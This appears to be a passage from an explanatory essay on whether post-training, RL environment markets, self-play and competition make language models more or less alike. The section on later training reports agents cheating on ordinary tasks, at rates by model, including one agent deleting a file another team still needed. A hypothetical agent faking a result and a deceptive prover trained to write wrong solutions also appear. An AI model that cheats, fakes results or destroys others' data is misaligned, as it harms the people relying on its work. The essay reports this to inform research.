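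The experiment measured skill, so it doesn't show that the copies would choose the same tree or metaphor. If training on chatbots' writing were the main cause of likeness, newer models should also be more alike than older ones, but the evidence from the census is mixed. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional over time, while some of the newest Claude models have become less so. When Parikh separates small models from large ones, there is no clear trend across the major companies as a group. This explanation would still be a version of Sutskever's, because chatbots would have written some of the shared data.

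A better test would be to pretrain two large models on very different text, keep everything else the same and compare their answers. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that a few open projects publish their data, code and intermediate versions, which would make a smaller test possible.

### Whether later training sets models apart

Sutskever's third step holds up best for conduct, meaning what models refuse to do, which values they favour and whether they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests the start-up released in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted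 a file another team was still using.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google's models probably share more pretraining data with each other than with OpenAI's, yet these two models' cheating rates differ by almost 55 percentage points. Sharing pretraining data therefore doesn't guarantee that models behave alike. But the two models come from different generations, so post-training may not explain the whole gap.

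Models from different companies also handle conflicts between values differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), a study led from Anthropic's fellows program, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve costs. The researchers scored how strongly twelve models' answers favoured each value and found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, OpenAI models efficiency, and Google models emotional depth.

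The researchers had looked for difficult cases, so the figure of 70,000 doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. Google and xAI were represented by one model each, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the company or the particular model. Some differences had nothing to do with training. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused many biology questions because Anthropic had put a separate safety filter around it. Zhang and colleagues list pretraining data, along with post-training, among the possible sources of the differences.

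Agents that behave differently can still have the same ideas. For example, two agents could propose the same experiment, and only one of them might fake the result. Patel had asked Sutskever about ideas, and the evidence for the third step is weaker for ideas than for conduct.

The best example of later training making models differ comes from two DeepSeek models in the census. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, which made V3.2 the third most unusual of the 105 models. Their most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. V3.2 descends from V3-0324 through further training and a new RL recipe, without a separate pretraining run, so Parikh attributes the gap to training after the base model. Much of the gap arises because V3.2 chooses less likely answers more often. At a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next word, the scores were closer,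 at 1.48 for V3-0324 and 2.03 for V3.2.

Most companies' post-training seems to have the opposite effect. The most conventional models in the census were heavily post-trained assistants such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, while models that hobbyists and small companies had tuned to have personas averaged 2.50 bits. The heavily post-trained models also tend to be larger and newer, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. Parikh also tested 25 models that can answer with or without first reasoning in writing, a skill that companies develop largely through RL. They averaged 1.54 bits with their usual reasoning settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. These results give little reason to expect that more of the same training will produce more varied ideas.

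### The market in RL environments

Sutskever expected RL to make models differ because, as he told Patel, "different people come up with different RL training". But companies don't always design their own RL training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, counted more than 35 start-ups selling RL environments. One large supplier, Mercor, describes itself in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* as the main supplier of data for training agents to the leading labs. Mercor's claim is a sales pitch, but it suggests that competing labs share some suppliers.

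Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around this market for the research group Epoch AI in 2026. Suppliers sell some environments to a single customer and others to several labs. An exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much, so labs have a good reason to share. The interviews don't show how many environments competing labs have in common. Labs were also building more of their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret, which could make their models differ more.

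Models can learn the same skills from separate environments. Barber and Denain found that demand for environments was concentrated on coding and office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. If Sutskever is right that teams design RL tasks with public tests in mind, companies that never share an environment are still training their models for the same tests. RL tasks also need a grader, which is much easier to build for a spreadsheet than for an original research idea.

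## Whether self-play and competition would make models differ

Competition could make models differ even when every company trains for the same tests if, as Sutskever suggested, agents that see one another's work choose different approaches. He came to this idea through self-play, which he used to value for a different reason.

### Sutskever's changing view of self-play

In June 2017, Sutskever sent Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, an update with a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". OpenAI (2024) published it in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during its legal fight with Musk. Sutskever called self-play "magical" because agents always give one another the right level of challenge, as a group of children do. However clever they become, their opponents are about as clever, so they have to keep improving to win. A month later he wrote that there might be enough computing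 power for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would then take another two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

Some early results encouraged Sutskever. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, agents with simulated bodies competed in simple physical games and learned to tackle, duck and fool their opponents. In a 2018 talk (Hart, 2018, *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*), he praised self-play as "a way of converting compute into data". He also admitted that nobody had yet taken an agent out of a self-play game and fine-tuned it for a useful task that couldn't otherwise be solved.

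By 2025 Sutskever was less enthusiastic about self-play. He told Patel that it had interested him because it makes models "using compute only, without data", which matters if data is the bottleneck. But he now finds its old form "too narrow", good only for negotiation, conflict, some social skills and strategy. He thinks self-play is still used in other forms, such as debate, prover-verifier training and models that judge other models' work.

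He hopes that competition in general will make models more diverse, and he considers self-play a special case of it. Earlier in the interview he said of companies that "competition loves specialization", and he seems to expect the same of agents. In the 2017 emails and the 2018 talk, competition was supposed to make agents more capable, but he didn't say that it would make them different from one another.

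### What each method rewards

In self-play, training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The opponent improves too, so the game stays hard. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one network for both players and told it in the prompt which side it was on. The winner scored 1 and the loser −1, so training rewarded an unusual move only if it helped to win. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, reward a player for being unpredictable, but this makes a model vary its own moves and gives it no reason to differ from another company's model.

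Debate can be adversarial or cooperative. In an adversarial debate, two models argue against each other because the rules assign them opposing answers, and the one the judge finds more convincing earns the reward. In a cooperative debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. If researchers then train the models on the majority's answer, a model gains nothing by disagreeing.

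In prover-verifier training, one model writes solutions and another judges whether they are correct. In one version, researchers also train a deceptive prover to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the verifier learns to catch them. They reward the honest prover when its solution is correct and the verifier accepts it, which encourages it to write clearly.

A verifier has a stronger incentive to be different than a self-play opponent or a debater, because it will miss mistakes and lose reward if it shares the prover's blind spots. But the training procedure needs a way to identify wrong solutions without relying on the verifier. If a similar model supplies the answer key, the prover and verifier lose no reward for errors that all three models share.

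All of these methods reward being right, winning or persuading. Sutskever's proposal needs a different kind of reward, because none of them rewards a model just for trying what other models have not.

### Splitting a prize

Suppose three agents can each choose approach A, which works with probability 0.6, or approach B, which works with probability 0.3. Agents that choose the same approach succeed or fail together, and whether A works is independent of whether B does. If each agent gets a reward of 1 when its approach works, the expected reward is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so all three choose A and the group succeeds 60% of the time.

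Now suppose that each approach carries its own prize of 1, which the agents using it have to split.

| Agents on A | Agents on B | Expected pay for each agent on A | Expected pay for each agent on B | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | – | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 72% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 72% |
| 0 | 3 | – | 0.10 | 30% |

With all three on A, an agent that moves to B raises its expected reward from 0.20 to 0.30. Once two are on A and one is on B, nobody gains by moving, because an agent leaving A would drop to 0.15 and the agent leaving B would drop to 0.20. The group now fails only when both approaches fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% of the time. Economists call this a congestion game, and Rosenthal showed in 1973 that such games always have a stable outcome of this kind (*The Coordination Gap*, 2026).

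The result depends on how the prize is split. If all successful agents share one prize, whichever approach they used, three agents on A still expect 0.20 each. An agent that moved to B would win the whole prize when only B works (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12) and a third of it when both work (0.18 ÷ 3 = 0.06). Its expected share would be 0.18, so it does better by staying on A. Competition makes the agents differ only if they lose more by crowding onto one approach than by choosing a worse one.

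The agents also have to avoid all making the same move. Three identical models that choose simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices, can separate only by choosing at random. With a separate prize for each approach, the stable strategy is to pick A about 81% of the time, and the group succeeds only about 65% of the time. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) notes that language models have difficulty randomising. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, copies of one model tended to do well when both had to make the same choice, but several of the smaller models scored very badly when they had to make different choices. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than simple baselines. Sutskever's agents would find this easier because they could see what the others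 were working on.

Even when the split works, identical models may only be dividing up options they already know. Suppose approach C works 90% of the time, but none of them thinks of it. Agents that only switch between A and B will never find it. Splitting the prize does raise the gain from finding C, from 0.3 under the original rule (0.6 to 0.9) to 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9). With enough trial and error in training, a model might come across it.

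Blind spots are a harder problem. Suppose A and B depend on the same assumption, and B works only in cases where A works too. Each agent's expected reward is unchanged, so two still choose A and one chooses B. The group looks as diverse as before, but it succeeds only 60% of the time.

### Self-play in language models

Several public proposals of self-play working with language models already existed when Patel asked Sutskever why there were none. Five months earlier, Liu and colleagues had published SPIRAL, in which they trained models through self-play on noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The average score of a small Qwen base model rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its self-play training contained no such questions. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games played by a stronger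 model raised its score only to 39.7%.

This is some evidence against Sutskever's view that self-play is too narrow, and it partly closes the gap he described in 2018. Liu and colleagues used another model to look for shared habits of reasoning. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games late in training and in 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculation, which is useful in poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. Models that had already been post-trained gained much less, however. A Llama assistant's score rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and that of a DeepSeek model already trained to reason rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from teaching a base model to use abilities it already had.

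Liu and colleagues measured performance and did not test whether self-play made models less alike. They trained three copies of one model, each on a different game, and the copies seemed to develop different strengths. When the copies played one another at a dice game that none had trained on, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist only 1.1%. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, all three won between 97% and 99% of their games at the same game. A large gap in direct competition can therefore reflect a difference that hardly matters against other opponents. The copies had also trained on different games, so competition may not be what made them differ.

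Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, has a model invent coding problems and then solve them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next words. Entropy fell during training, so the model became more predictable. It fell more slowly when the researchers trained only the solver and left the problem-setter unchanged. Entropy measures variety within one model, so two models could each become more predictable while settling on different answers. But these results provide no evidence that self-play restores the variety that ordinary RL removes.

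Self-play may also produce problems that are worded differently but teach a model the same skill. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion" and counters it by penalising problems that resemble earlier ones and by measuring variety in the skills that problems require.

### Whether competitors grow apart

The most direct test of whether competition makes agents differ comes from Core War, a game in which programs share one computer's memory and each tries to make the others crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, a study from MIT and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write and modify the programs. They began each of 96 separate runs with a different human-written program. In every round of the full version, they searched for a new program that could beat all the earlier ones in its run.

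The researchers compared the programs' behaviour by recording how well each did against 317 programs written by people. Over successive rounds, programs from different runs became more alike by this measure, while their code stayed as varied as before. The programs also got better at beating unfamiliar opponents. Competition seems to have pushed programs with different code towards the same all-round style of play. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

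The trend was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. One language model wrote all the programs, which may have helped make them alike. But the runs drew closer even though the search deliberately kept programs with different behaviour within each round.

The reward may explain this result. Surviving programs share the points equally whatever strategies they use, much like the agents sharing a single prize in the example above, so a program gains by outlasting its opponents and gets nothing extra for being unusual. The runs also never competed with one another, so the result doesn't test Sutskever's idea of agents watching their rivals. The setup is closer to several companies each running self-play in private, and in that case the result counts against him.

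Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, found that competition produced specialists, but among much simpler learners. These learners chose from a fixed list of methods to predict things such as commodity prices, weather and traffic under changing conditions. Only the best performer in each round learned from it. Li scored how strongly each learner favoured one condition, from 0 for no preference to 1 for complete specialisation. The average was 0.75 when learners earned a bonus for sticking to their speciality. Without the bonus, it was above 0.30, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline.

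This score doesn't show that the learners differed, because they would all score 1 if they all specialised in the same condition. The population's use of 87% of the available methods is better evidence. Li also offers a proof that two learners with the same preferences can't be in a stable outcome when there are more learners than niches. The proof can't be right as stated, because in the prize-splitting example two of the three agents share A and neither gains by leaving, even if A and B are equally good. The experiment is still a fair demonstration that winner-take-all competition can divide up work, but the learners divided up methods that Li had given them and didn't invent any new ones.

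*PopGen* (2026) reports five experiments in which four game-playing agents learned where to meet a partner through separate runs of cooperative self-play, each from a different random starting point. The four agents chose four different landmarks in only one experiment, and in another they all chose the same one. This suggests that self-play does little to make agents differ. It doesn't show that self-play makes them more alike, because four agents picking landmarks at random would choose four different ones only 9% of the time.

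### Keeping models apart directly

Researchers can also keep models different without making them compete. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) had several copies of one model debate mathematics problems cooperatively. They then trained each copy on its own successful answers instead of pooling the answers. Over five rounds, the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model rose from 58.8% to 66.0%. A single model trained on its own answers stopped improving after one round and then got worse.

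The researchers measured diversity as well as accuracy, using the probability each copy assigned to the others' answers and the distance between the answers' embeddings. The copies grew more different by the first measure and stayed about as different by the second, while the single model's answers became much less varied. This fits Sutskever's claim that models are alike because they share data, since training on separate data kept the copies different. It doesn't show that the copies had different blind spots. An answer counted as successful if it matched the majority vote, so when most copies made the same mistake, training reinforced it.

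A more forceful method is to reward difference directly. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained five small add-ons to one model while pushing their writing styles apart. A simple classifier could tell the five versions apart by style, and each lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. Yet together they solved no more problems than five versions trained independently. A company could use this method to make its models sound different from a rival's without making them better at catching the rival's mistakes.

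Subramaniam and colleagues repeated their experiment with models from four companies, but each group contained copies of only one model. Liu and colleagues trained a model against opponents from Mistral and Google, but those opponents stayed fixed, and the study measured only how well the trained model performed. Two studies of cooperative training had models from different families learn together, with mixed results. In *Co-RL* (2026), models trained one another without an answer key, and performance improved more when they came from different families. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) tested pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems. Among the hardest third of problems, two Qwen models both solved 48% of those that at least one of them solved, compared with 51% for a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4, so the model from another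 company was no more likely to succeed where its partner failed.
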